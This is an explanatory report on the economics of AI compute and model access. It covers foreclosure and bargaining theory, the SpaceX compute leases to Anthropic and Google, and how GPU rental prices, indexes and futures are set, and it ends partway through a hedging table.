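Economists call it foreclosure when a dominant firm tries to extend its power into its competitors' market by denying them proper access to something they need. In the 1970s, Chicago School lawyers, notably Robert Bork and Richard Posner, doubted that this made sense. They argued that the only supplier of an essential input can already collect all the available profit through its price, so it has no reason to exclude efficient customers.

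In *A Primer on Foreclosure*, Rey and Tirole (2006) explain the reply to the Chicago School, which is that a holder often cannot collect that profit because it cannot promise to stop selling. Suppose a developer with no service of its own supplies two companies whose services are identical, in the same market as before. It would like each to sell 20 units at a price of 60, which would yield the full 1,600. But once the first company has signed, the developer can secretly offer the second 30 units. The price falls to 50, and the second company's sales bring in 900 above cost instead of 800. The first company's 20 units then sell for 1,000, which is less than the 1,200 it agreed to pay.

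The first company can foresee this, so it refuses to pay 1,200. With secret contracts, each company ends up with about 27 units and the developer earns 1,422. With ten companies, the developer would earn only 529. The developer can protect its profit by giving one company exclusive rights, by building a reputation for refusing everyone else, or by selling the service directly and keeping the model away from competitors.

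Evidence from other industries is mixed. In laboratory experiments that Rey and Tirole describe, the seller's profit was often lower when its offers were secret, though the results only partly matched the theory. Research on cable television found that operators that owned channels excluded competing channels. But a study of US Steel's long lease on iron-ore land in 1906 concluded that the lease had benefited the railways, the largest buyers of steel. The company seems to have taken control of the ore to become more efficient.

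A holder can also supply a competitor on worse terms without refusing outright. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI model and also sells an application built on it. It can make competing applications worse by giving them slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features, all of which are hard for outsiders to detect. In the model, the company serves competitors worse than itself if

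α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the company gains when customers move to its own application. It depends on the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model (α), the company's profit per customer (m), its market share (S) and each competitor's market share (s). The right side is the access revenue the company loses when competitors leave. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a competitor stays (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service (η) and the quality the competitor receives (q).

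Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 0.6, m = 1.67, S = 0.4 and s = 0.2. The left side is about 0.32. If p = 0.5, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the right side is 0.25, and the company gives its competitors worse service. If competitors are twice as ready to leave (η = 1), the right side rises to 0.5 and the company has no reason to give them worse service.

Using public data up to April 2026, Besanson judges that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives of this kind among four large providers. For Anthropic, he finds a low risk in consumer products and a higher one in coding tools, where Claude Code competes with products built on the same Claude models. These rankings are based partly on his judgement, and nobody has yet measured a difference in service quality. The model also assumes a single provider, and Besanson acknowledges that software for switching between providers weakens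 the incentive.

Holders may also change the terms over time. Besanson and Celani (2026), in a companion paper with the same main title, discuss a pattern called "open early / closed late", in which the holder first offers generous access so that other companies build on it, then tightens the terms once switching has become expensive. A buyer who fears this will pay less for access or insist on a long contract.

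### Bargaining with private information

Some sales fail even when no competitor is involved and both sides would gain. If a block of compute is worth 40 to the holder and 70 to the buyer, and both know these numbers, they can easily settle on 55. In practice, neither knows how much the chips are worth to the other, and each has reason to bluff.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no bargaining procedure can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The proof assumes one seller and one buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw from a range. It also assumes that the two ranges overlap, that either party may walk away, and that no outsider contributes money.

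One procedure makes bluffing pointless by charging the buyer the seller's stated valuation, 40, and paying the seller the buyer's, 70. Neither can get a better price by lying, because each person's statement affects only whether the sale happens. But somebody has to supply the difference of 30, which is the entire gain from the sale.

Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how much the parties lose without such a subsidy when each party's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The figures here use a scale of 0 to 100. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple procedure for this case, in which both parties name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the item.

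Each party does best by shading their price. The seller asks for two-thirds of their valuation plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 8.3. A holder with a valuation of 40 asks for 51.7 and a buyer with a valuation of 70 offers 55, so they trade at 53.3. But a buyer with a valuation of 60 offers only 48.3, so a sale that would have created a gain of 20 fails. With these strategies, the parties trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

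The buyer has the higher valuation in half of all possible pairs, but a sale occurs in only 28% of them, so nearly half of the worthwhile sales fail. The lost sales are the ones with the smallest gains, so the procedure still captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better in this case without a subsidy.

*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) examines a simpler method, in which a third party sets a price and the two sides can only accept or refuse it, so bluffing gains them nothing. In the same example, a price of 50 captures 75% of the possible gain. No trade happens when both valuations are on the same side of 50, so a holder at 55 and a buyer at 90 would miss a gain of 35. If both valuations come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average always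 captures at least half of the possible gain. A published rental rate could serve as the fixed price for compute if both sides agreed to follow it.

Bargaining failures favour whoever already has the chips. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) extended the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and found that, under their assumptions, even the most efficient bargaining procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are.

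The theorem applies less to some sales of compute than to others. If everyone knows that a holder's idle chips are worth at most 10 to it and at least 30 to the buyer, any price from 10 to 30 is always acceptable to both. Trade also approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, according to a series of results cited in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. Many firms trade small lots of a common chip like the H100. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Meta's chief AI officer in 2026 to ask for capacity, each side had few alternatives of that size and could only guess how much the deal was worth to the other.

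### Other reasons for withholding

Holders often commit their chips before they arrive. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which one company holds the chips, the lease to the user and the debt that paid for the equipment. Investors lend against the lease payments, with the chips as collateral, and the chip designer Broadcom provides limited support if something goes wrong. The lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion by summer 2027, in roughly 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The owner of such chips probably cannot offer them to another buyer, even at a better price, because its lenders are relying on the existing lease.

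A holder may also keep chips idle in case it needs them later. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Too much capacity reduces their profit margins, and too little sends customers to competitors. The chief executive of Instinct, a fast-growing AI assistant, has said he struggled with whether to buy compute for 100 million future users, since the company could fail if they never came.

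Suppose a holder has a spare block of compute for the next three months. There is a 30% chance that its own demand will surge, in which case the block will be worth 200. Otherwise the block will sit idle. Keeping it is worth 60 on average, so the holder refuses a buyer's offer of 50, even though the block will probably go unused. If the holder can take the block back when it needs it, the buyer may offer only 30, but the holder now expects 90 in total, because it receives the 30 and can still use the block if demand surges.

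Cloud companies already sell some capacity on interruptible terms, at a discount that depends on how much work an interruption destroys. Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, argue that new methods let a computing job pause and resume on different hardware without errors. If this works for large jobs, buyers could accept interruptions more easily. Zang and Andrade also attribute much of smaller owners' idle capacity to the upfront cost of taking part and the lack of a convenient marketplace, so these owners may be willing to sell but have no practical way to do it.

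A company that sells model calls runs a different risk, because a buyer can use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using it on OpenAI's models. A seller can't easily charge an imitator more, since the imitator's requests may look like everyone else's. If a developer earns a profit of 10 from each of 100 customers, its total profit is 1,000. If one customer secretly uses the answers to build a competing service, and this costs the developer 576 a year for two years, as in the example with g = 0.5, the loss of 1,152 is larger than the profit from all 100 customers. The developer might then withdraw the product, limit its use or sell only to customers it trusts.

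Legal liability can have the same effect, because the penalty may not depend on the price. Under the US rule of November 2026, an operator that gives Chinese companies too much compute without a licence risks losing access to American chips. For example, a rental to a customer with unclear ownership might earn 2 million dollars. If the operator estimates a 1% chance that the rental would cost it future business worth 500 million, the expected loss is 5 million, so it refuses. The customer may be legitimate, but checking this may cost more than the rental is worth. The risk of harm to third parties, such as through fraud or cyberattacks, can lead developers to refuse customers for similar reasons.

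A holder also has to protect its reputation. If it sells capacity and then cannot serve its own users, they may not come back. A company known for favouring its own products can lose rental customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that more AI users would choose vendors that prove they do not use customers' knowledge for their own benefit (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*).

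Sometimes the concern is strong enough that a company splits up. Rey and Tirole discuss AT&T's 1995 decision to separate its telephone-equipment business. The regional phone companies were major buyers of its equipment and were about to compete with AT&T in telephone service. They might have bought elsewhere for fear that the equipment business would favour its parent, so AT&T could have earned more by separating the two. A cloud company that also develops AI models faces a milder version of this problem when it rents chips to another developer.

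### Hoarding and ordinary caution

The term "hoarding" is useful only if it means holding capacity to keep it from others or to keep prices high. People often accuse companies with idle chips of hoarding, but a company may also keep spare chips for a possible rush of customers, and would do so even if no competitor wanted them. Idle time of around 30% is therefore no evidence of hoarding in the running of AI models, where Zhu calculated average use of 69%.

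How a holder treats different buyers is better evidence of its motive. A holder that keeps chips in case it needs them should refuse a hospital as readily as a competing lab, and should accept either on terms that let it take the chips back. A holder that rents to hospitals but refuses the lab the same chips at the same price is probably protecting its market, unless the lab poses some special legal or security risk. Public reports seldom contain enough detail to apply this test. Hindustan Times, for example, gives no reason for Meta's decision not to supply Anthropic. Meta may have needed the chips, worried about helping a competitor, or both.

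Shortages can also lead companies to overbuy even when they don't want to exclude others. Some have signed contracts for more capacity than they need as a hedge against unreliable supply. If many companies do this, less capacity remains for everyone else, which makes hedging seem sensible.

Buying compute purely to keep it from a competitor is profitable only in special circumstances. In the earlier example of identical services at g = 1, suppose an outside supplier owns a block of compute that the competitor needs to enter the market. The competitor would pay up to 711 for it, but the existing developer would lose 889 if the competitor entered, so the developer can outbid the competitor and leave the block idle. If two outside suppliers each own such a block, the developer has to buy both for at least 711 each. The total of 1,422 is more than the 889 it would lose from the competitor's entry,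 so buying both would be unprofitable.

### When refusal does not keep a competitor out

Much of the theory of refusal assumes that the buyer cannot get what it needs elsewhere. Kitagawa and colleagues also considered a competitor that can develop its own technology at a cost. At g = 1, if that cost is 500, the competitor would still earn 211 after paying it. It therefore enters even if the developer refuses to sell access, and the developer's profit falls to 711. If the developer instead sells access for 500, its total rises to 1,211.

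Rey and Tirole conclude that a holder whose customers could turn to an inferior supplier generally does better by supplying them a limited amount than by refusing, because it can share in what they save by using the better product.

Competition among holders can make them more willing to sell. Suppose two developers sell the identical service, each earns 711, and either could supply a third company. If the third company enters, all three earn 400. The developer that supplies it loses 311 and the newcomer gains 400, so a fee of 350 leaves both better off. With a single developer, the same sale was impossible because that developer bore the entire loss of 889. Here, the second developer also loses 311 but receives none of the fee. If the first developer expects the second to sell anyway, it has even more reason to sell, since it will lose the 311 either way.

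Anthropic's search for compute in 2026 fits this reasoning. Meta turned the company down, but SpaceX, which owns the competing AI developer xAI, agreed to lease it compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also supplying Anthropic, even though Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models or assistants. Meta's refusal could at most have delayed Anthropic's compute or made it more expensive.

This remedy works only if other suppliers have something to sell. When every large cloud is full, a buyer cannot threaten to go elsewhere, and a competitor's refusal can delay the buyer's plans by months. Buyers also have more alternatives for compute than for models. A buyer refused H100s by one company can use H100s from another, but few companies have models that match the best. Besanson argues that the profit from withholding the most capable tier of models therefore lasts longer, since competition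 among ordinary models does not erode it.

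## Compute leases between competing AI companies

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Three months later it began renting chips to Anthropic and then Google, whose models compete with Grok. These leases are the clearest test so far of whether rivals will trade compute, because they are very large and SpaceX and Anthropic had to disclose them to investors before listing their shares.

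### What SpaceX leased

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic's announcement, did not include the price or length of the lease. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its listing prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which also covers Colossus II, a newer group of data centres in and near Memphis. SpaceX later put the total for both sites at about 325,000 chips.

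Google signed its own lease with SpaceX on 5 June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029, roughly $30 billion in all. If SpaceX missed a 30 September delivery deadline, Google could leave after a month's grace or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The New York Times later put Google's payments at about $800 million a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. The reason for the difference is unclear. If the fee fell in proportion to the number of chips, $800 million a month would cover about 96,000.

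In June, SpaceX also leased compute to a smaller customer, the startup Reflection AI, which was still training its models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

### Two companies' filings

By the time Anthropic filed its own listing documents on 26 October, the deal had more than doubled in size. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' disclosures.

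| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total if the leases run to the end | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice, for either party | 90 days | 90 days |
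| Earliest possible end | about November 2026 | about April and June 2027 |

The filings describe the deal at different dates, so they may not conflict. Anthropic disclosed that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since June. In its August report, SpaceX told investors only that customers could usually give notice after an initial period of "a number of months", which fits either set of dates.

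In late May, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", which taken literally means at least nine months. The final prospectus allowed notice after three months, so the minimum was about six. The two descriptions agree if Musk counted the notice period as part of the 180 days. He also wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. A company leasing out chips it may want back has good reason to ask for a short term, even if the buyer would pay more for a longer commitment.

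The $120.5 billion total is the most Anthropic would pay SpaceX, because either company can end their two agreements early. If either gives notice as soon as it can, both agreements will end by about the end of June 2027. Anthropic would then pay at most seven monthly fees from December, or about $22 billion. By contrast, its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, and it has to pay even for capacity it does not use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

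### The right to reclaim the chips

On the day of the announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

The evidence that this right exists is weak because it rests on Musk's post. The press release did not include the condition, and neither Euronews (2026) nor Fortune (2026) could establish whether the contract did. The public cannot check because SpaceX concluded, and argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission, that it did not have to publish the agreements. One of its arguments was that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The published terms give SpaceX no other way to leave.

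SpaceX's right to take the chips back on 90 days' notice probably matters more than the disputed clause about harm to humanity. Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can use that right for any reason, including to hurt a competitor. The clause would give SpaceX more power only before then, or if it let SpaceX act in less than 90 days. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports that Musk wrote in July that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly. Anthropic has no published guarantee beyond that.

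### The price of a GPU-hour

Based on the first disclosed figures, the estimated price is about $7.80 per GPU-hour ($1.25 billion divided by 220,000 chips and 730 hours).

That figure is too high because the fee covered chips at both sites, while the 220,000 were all at Colossus 1. With 325,000 chips, the price falls to $5.27. The same calculation for Google gives $11.46, more than twice as much. All these figures assume every chip is available every hour of the month, and include the processors, storage and networking that come with the chips.

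The gap between the two customers probably reflects the hardware. Colossus 1 contains a mix of H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s, according to TechInformed. Google's chips may not have been installed when it signed. Cape Fear Advisors infers this from the billing, since a seller with 110,000 chips already running would be unlikely to have waited until October to charge the full fee. The inference is reasonable, but SpaceX has not confirmed it.

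The mixture also makes it hard to compare the fee with market rents. Rental indexes generally quote one model of chip at a time, and neither company has published how the fee divides between old and new chips. If the chips at Colossus 1 were worth $3 an hour on average, the other 105,000 chips would have to cost about $10 an hour to bring the average up to $5.27, which is not far from Google's rate. If the Colossus 1 chips were worth $4 an hour, the others would cost about $8. The leases could therefore have been close to market prices, or some way above or below them, and it is unclear whether Anthropic paid extra for dealing with a rival.

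The October figures are even less informative because they don't include a chip count. $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips at Anthropic's earlier rate, but about 370,000 at Google's.

### Why SpaceX sold

SpaceX's prospectus presented the Anthropic deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Musk said SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Bloomberg later reported, as summarised in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), that SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 because it had tried to link it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and had run into delays between the sites, an ageing network and mismatched chips.

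Mismatched chips are a particular problem in training, because the chips each do part of a calculation, exchange results and then start the next step together. If new chips finish a step in one second and old ones need two, the whole cluster takes two seconds and the new chips sit idle half the time. Mismatched chips matter less for inference, or serving users, because each replica of a model runs on its own group of chips and a slow group delays only its own users. Colossus 1 was therefore worth more to Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly for inference, than to a company that wanted to train on it.

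SpaceX was also using its chips poorly. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* cites a report by The Information that Colossus achieved about 11% of its theoretical computing speed, compared with 40% at competing labs. The New York Times reported that the data centre had used less than half its capacity in 2025. These measures differ, since a chip can be in use all day and still run far below its top speed, but both suggest that SpaceX gave up little by leasing.

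SpaceX's AI division also did not have many customers to protect. Downloads of its Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, though a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure. In the model of sales between rivals, a holder refuses to sell when the sale would reduce its own profit by more than the buyer can pay. SpaceX's AI division had no profit to lose, having made an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter. Refusing would not have removed Anthropic from the market either, since Anthropic had other suppliers.

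The contracts also came at a good time for SpaceX, which made its prospectus public on 20 May and began trading on 12 June. Fortune calculated that the Anthropic and Google contracts together would bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* argued that the Anthropic contract did more than any other disclosure to justify the valuation. That is one commentator's opinion, but a large new source of income plainly benefits a company about to sell shares. The listing may also explain why SpaceX accepted Anthropic as a customer in May after Musk had spent the winter insulting it.

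### Why Anthropic and Google paid

Dario Amodei told a developer conference in May that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic metered users that spring because it had underestimated this growth.

Anthropic had already contracted for a lot of compute elsewhere, but much of it would arrive too late. Amazon was to supply nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and capacity from a deal with Google and Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027. SpaceX could supply more than 300 megawatts within a month. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying customers and removed the tighter peak-hour limits that some of them faced, so the lease also benefited people who would never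 have rented chips themselves.

The price was high, but Anthropic could afford it. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Even $7.80 an hour could have been worth paying if the SpaceX chips kept customers from leaving for a competitor.

Google's purchase is more surprising, since it has its own chips and is one of the largest owners of AI compute in the world. The Next Web reported that Google described the lease as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. Google could not build capacity fast enough, and it chose to pay a rival rather than turn customers away.

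### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX's AI division took in about $7.6 billion in the quarter to September, more than nine times as much as a year earlier, and most of it came from renting out capacity, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The division made an operating profit of $431 million, after a loss of $1.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

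One customer, which SpaceX calls "Customer B", supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5% of the company's total revenue and two-thirds of its AI division's revenue. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, identified the customer as Anthropic. The amount is consistent with this, since it averages about $1.7 billion a month, between the June fee of $1.25 billion and the $3.1 billion due from December. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in the same three months, so the rent is still far from covering that spending.

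SpaceX's own AI projects now compete with paying customers for GPUs. At $5.27 per GPU-hour, an experiment that uses 10,000 GPUs for a month costs the company about $38 million in lost rent, assuming it could have rented them out. In August Musk renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted GPUs, and told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores, according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*.

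SpaceX then cut back its own AI work, ending its AI companions project in September and disbanding the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in November. That month the president of the AI division, Mike Nicolls, told employees that the company was falling behind Anthropic. The leases don't explain all of this, because Grok was losing users before SpaceX signed them. The rent gives SpaceX money to catch up, but SpaceX also gives up rent on every chip it keeps for its own AI work.

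### Conditions that may not apply elsewhere

These deals were easier than most partly because the customers were American companies using chips in the United States, so SpaceX needed no export licence. A Chinese company that wanted 325,000 chips from a data centre in Japan would be asking for more than 400 times the amount that BIS allows without a licence.

The customers were also very large. A provider that leases a whole data centre to one customer avoids most of the work of finding, checking and billing users. The Reflection lease suggests that SpaceX will deal with younger companies, but a startup looking for 120 chips can conclude little from any of these contracts.

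The original lease was for a site that SpaceX could not use well, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would rent its best chips to a rival. But Anthropic soon gained GB200 chips at Colossus II as well. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, defines those data centres as part of the company's own training cluster. By the June count, roughly a third of Anthropic's chips were there. SpaceX was evidently willing to lease some of its good hardware, though it has not disclosed how much it kept or where the capacity added since June is.

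The leases also transferred compute alone. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had to give the other its models.

### The first exit dates

Anthropic and SpaceX can first give notice in January 2027, and the fall in some rents in the autumn may influence whether they do. If Anthropic could find comparable capacity for 30% less than its current fee, it would save about $930 million a month, and threatening to leave might be enough to win a discount. If large clusters are still getting more expensive, as Musk maintains, SpaceX would be the one asking for new terms. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres, leasing the chips and the buildings separately.

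On 18 November, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, Musk said that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and wanted much more capacity, perhaps another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic has not confirmed this. SpaceX's entire computing capacity was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, so such an expansion would take years to build. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which had circulated on X a week before the summit, the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite.

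## How the price of computing time is set

Anthropic and SpaceX negotiated their rent in private, as do the parties to most large rentals of AI chips. No exchange publishes a price for a GPU-hour as exchanges do for oil or copper, so buyers have to estimate the going rate from advertised prices, surveys and reports of other deals. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it.

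### Contracts, posted prices and brokers

Pricing depends mainly on the length of the contract. AI labs often sign for four or five years and rent clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The seller is often a neocloud, a newer kind of company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Neoclouds like these contracts because they can borrow against a lease that lasts as long as the loan. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and resells the compute to a lab. The lender can then rely on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps a share of the revenue.

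Startups and smaller labs mostly sign contracts of three months to three years. Large labs also use this market when they need extra capacity, so the one-year rate is usually the first to rise in a shortage. The parties negotiate these prices, so bargaining power matters. Until late 2025, neoclouds competed for customers to fill their chips. By spring 2026, they could choose their customers and start dates, and ask for more than 20% in advance even on long contracts.

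Providers usually post a price for shorter rentals and may leave it unchanged for months. They cut it if too many chips sit idle and raise it if the chips stay fully rented. In a shortage, the chips therefore tend to sell out before the price rises. In early 2026 on-demand chips of every type were sold out, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s. Existing customers kept their chips because they might not get them back. A chip worth $2.60 an hour to its current user and $5 to a newcomer could easily stay with the current user.

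Some tenants divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Others went to Amazon's spot market, where customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for each B200, the main successor to the H100. Brokers such as Ornn find short contracts for startups at neoclouds and data centres, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

### Why GPU-hours differ

An H100 offered at $2.50 an hour may be more expensive to use than one offered at $3.00. Silicon Data, a company that collects rental prices, found that the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38% in real conditions, according to the AI news site Transformer. If the $2.50 chip does 38% less work per hour, work that costs $3.00 on the other chip costs $4.03 on it.

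Much of the difference in price comes from the equipment around the chip, including memory, cooling and network. A fast network is worth a lot to a company training a model on 1,000 chips but almost nothing to someone running a small model on one, so no single adjustment for network speed would be right for both.

Location affects how quickly users get answers and determines which export rules apply. Reserved chips cost more than interruptible ones, and the start date can affect the price just as much. In spring 2026, buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so chips available immediately cost more.

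The industry has tried to define a standard unit. CME and Silicon Data use one hour of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, with fixed conversions for other chips, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills in a smaller unit, and an H100 running at peak speed supplies about 3.2 of these an hour. These units make different chips easier to compare, but they don't distinguish between the products offered at $3.00 and $2.50.

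### A price that follows demand

A fixed price cannot ration chips when demand jumps. Zang and Andrade propose a marketplace that posts a new price in each period, based on the load:

load = number of jobs ÷ number of providers willing to work at the floor price

If enough providers are available at the floor price, a preset minimum, customers pay that price. Otherwise, the price rises with the load according to a fixed formula.

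Suppose the floor is $2.00 an hour and 100 providers will work for that. The number of jobs customers want to run is 375 − 50 × price, so there would be 275 jobs at the floor. The marketplace uses this formula:

price = 2 + 0.8 × (load − 1)

At $3.00 there are 225 jobs, so the load is 2.25 and the formula gives $3.00. No other price works, because a higher price would reduce the number of jobs, which would lower the price the formula gives. Zang and Andrade prove that there is always one such price under their assumptions. They count only providers willing to work at the floor because, if the load included every provider that a higher price attracted, a price rise would lower the load that had justified it.

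This price does not guarantee enough providers. Suppose 250 providers are available at $3.00 and 150 more join for each dollar the price rises. All 225 jobs can then run. If the formula used 0.4 instead of 0.8, the price would settle at about $2.58, with 246 jobs and only 187 providers, so 59 customers would go without.

Zang and Andrade give a condition that rules out such shortages. In this example, supply and demand balance at $2.875, where there are 131 more jobs than floor providers, or 150 extra jobs for each dollar above the floor. Dividing the 100 floor providers by 150 gives 0.67, so a multiplier of 0.67 or more is enough to prevent a shortage. An operator would have to estimate these numbers from past trading, since it cannot observe what customers would do at prices it has never charged.

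The marketplace gives each job to the provider that reports the lowest cost among those available for long enough. It pays that provider the next-lowest cost reported by a suitable provider, up to the posted price. Suppose three providers report costs of $2.10, $2.40 and $2.90, and customers pay the posted price of $3.00. The first provider gets the job and receives $2.40, and the platform keeps the remaining 60 cents. That provider gains nothing by exaggerating its cost, because it would still receive $2.40 if it reported $2.30 and would lose the job if it reported $2.50.

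Choosing the cheapest provider can waste long periods of availability. Suppose provider A is cheap and available for ten hours, while B is expensive and available for two. A two-hour job arrives first and goes to A. When a ten-hour job arrives, neither provider has enough time left to run it, although both jobs would have run if the short one had gone to B. Zang and Andrade prove that the marketplace always matches at least half as many jobs as the best possible assignment would, and this example shows that it sometimes matches only half. The guarantee applies to the number of jobs and not their value, so a medical simulation and a hobby project count equally.

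The design also assumes that providers have no other use for their chips and that jobs can pause on one machine and resume on another. The first assumption may hold for someone with an idle workstation, but not for a cloud company with its own AI products. Zang and Andrade acknowledge that the halving is most likely in data centres, which tend to be cheap and available for long periods. They have not yet tested the design with records of real jobs.

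### From many rents to one index

Until a marketplace like this handles much of the trade, an index is the closest thing to a public price. Index providers collect different kinds of prices. CF Benchmarks automatically gathers advertised on-demand rates for H100s. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers each month about one-year contracts. It publishes the middle range of their answers and checks it against actual deals. Compute Desk uses verified prices from private deals for large blocks of reserved capacity.

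Advertised prices are easy to check, but customers may not pay them. Private transactions show what customers paid, though their prices must be adjusted for differences between contracts before anyone can compare them. For example, an index provider that wants the price of a standard one-year H100 contract might find a three-year deal for 1,000 chips at $2.40 per chip-hour. It adds 20 cents because longer contracts are cheaper per hour and subtracts 10 cents for an unusually good network, which gives an adjusted price of $2.50. If a second deal for 500 chips has an adjusted price of $2.80, the average weighted by number of chips is $2.60. The accuracy of the index depends partly on whether those adjustments are right.

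The average price can also change because the set of providers changes. If three providers advertise at $2.00, $2.50 and $3.00, the average is $2.50. If the cheapest sells out and withdraws its price, the average rises to $2.75, even though no provider has raised its price. SemiAnalysis describes one of its other indexes as a weighted average that resists such jumps.

SemiAnalysis' one-year rent for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports that Ornn's H100 price, which tracks current rentals, reached $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3 to 9%, which would put it between about $2.68 and $2.85. If the 60% rise in the one-year rate over the twelve months to October 2026 also started from $1.70, the rate that month was about $2.70. Customers who paid $14 for B200s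 on Amazon's spot market needed chips immediately, so that price is weak evidence about longer contracts. The later fall of 30 to 40% in some multiyear rates for newer chips may likewise have left on-demand prices unchanged for a while.

### Hedging with futures

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. The compute futures that exchanges want to list settle in cash, so no chips change hands and one party pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index.

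Suppose an AI company needs 100,000 GPU-hours next June, or about 137 chips running for the whole month. The futures price for June is $3.00, so it buys 137 contracts of 730 GPU-hours each. In June the index settles at $3.60. The company receives 60 cents for each hour, or about $60,000. It rents its chips for $360,000, so its net cost is $300,000, as planned. A cloud company that expects to rent out chips in June can sell futures to protect itself if rents fall.

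The hedge works this well only if the company's own rent moves with the index. If its rent rises to $3.90 while the index settles at $3.60, the company pays $390,000, receives $60,000 and ends up $30,000 over budget. Traders call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk.

| Index in June | Company's own rent | Rent paid | Gain or loss on futures | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.60 | $3.60 | $360,000 | +$60,000 | $300,000 |
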